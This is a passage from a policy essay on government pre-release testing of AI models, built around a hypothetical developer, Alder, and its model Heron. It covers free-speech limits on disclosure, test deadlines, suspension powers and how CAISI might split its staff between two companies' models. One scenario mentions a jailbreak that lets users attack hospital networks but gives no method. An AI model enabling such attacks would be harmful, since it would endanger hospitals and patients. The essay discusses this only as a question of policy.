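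A more specific legal objection is that disclosure mandates may violate free speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably couldn't make the social media company X report how it defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. An AI developer could argue that having to explain why a remaining risk is acceptable also forces it to express an opinion. The state would reply that a test result is a fact about a product, and courts give governments more room to require factual disclosures. That reply is stronger for a statement like "Heron succeeded in seven of ten attempts" than for a required discussion of Heron's risks. A ban on publishing model weights would raise a separate dispute over whether releasing a model is itself speech.

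### A worked example: testing with a deadline

If Congress adopted OpenAI's plan and gave CAISI 30 days for each test, CAISI would have until 31 August to test a model submitted on 1 August.

If CAISI hasn't finished by then, Alder can release Heron in September without penalty. OpenAI's plan has no rule on what Alder must publish about an unfinished test. Alder might also have caused the delay by answering CAISI's questions slowly, so the law should pause the deadline while CAISI is waiting for information from the developer. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. This would give CAISI time to finish an important test, but it would also delay Heron because the agency is short of staff. Even without an extension, Alder might have to wait before selling Heron to federal agencies, because OpenAI also wants them to avoid models that haven't gone through a recognised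 evaluation.

Now suppose CAISI finishes on time and finds a jailbreak that lets ordinary users attack hospital networks. It recommends that Alder lock Heron's cyber functions until Alder fixes the problem. Alder can release the model anyway, but it must publish the finding and explain its decision. Customers may leave, and a court may later treat the warning as evidence of negligence. But a detailed warning would help attackers repeat the jailbreak. If Alder publishes only a vague version, hospitals learn less and the company faces less public pressure.

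The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend Heron if the danger met the bill's standard of an imminent catastrophic risk. Under Anthropic's draft, officials would have to convince a judge that the likely damage exceeded set thresholds for deaths, injuries or financial losses. Seven successes on a simulated office network wouldn't prove that alone, though a working attack on many hospitals might. Requiring a judge's approval would better protect against a mistaken or political order, but the hearing would take time, and Heron might already be on sale.

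Finally, suppose Birch has caught up and submits a model on 11 August, with a deadline of 10 September. Each test takes CAISI's whole team 25 days. The team can test one model at a time, or split equally between the two until Heron's deadline and then move everyone to Birch's model.

| CAISI's approach | Share of Heron's test finished by 31 August | Share of the test of Birch's model finished by 10 September |
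|---|---|---|
| One model at a time | 100% | 60% |
| Split the team | 80% | 80% |

Splitting the team treats the companies equally but leaves both tests unfinished. Splitting may still be better if CAISI tests for the worst dangers first. If CAISI tests one model at a time, a company that expects bad results has a reason to submit its model just after a rival's and hope that the deadline arrives before its own model is tested.

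An extension closes that loophole but can give one company a longer lead over another. With enough staff, CAISI could finish with Alder's Heron on 26 August and Birch's model on 5 September, giving Alder a 10-day lead. With one team and an extension, it wouldn't finish with Birch's model until 20 September, and Alder's lead would grow to 25 days. CAISI could hold both models until then, but that would delay Heron by 25 days because of Birch's application. Hiring a second team would be fairer to both companies, if CAISI could find the people.
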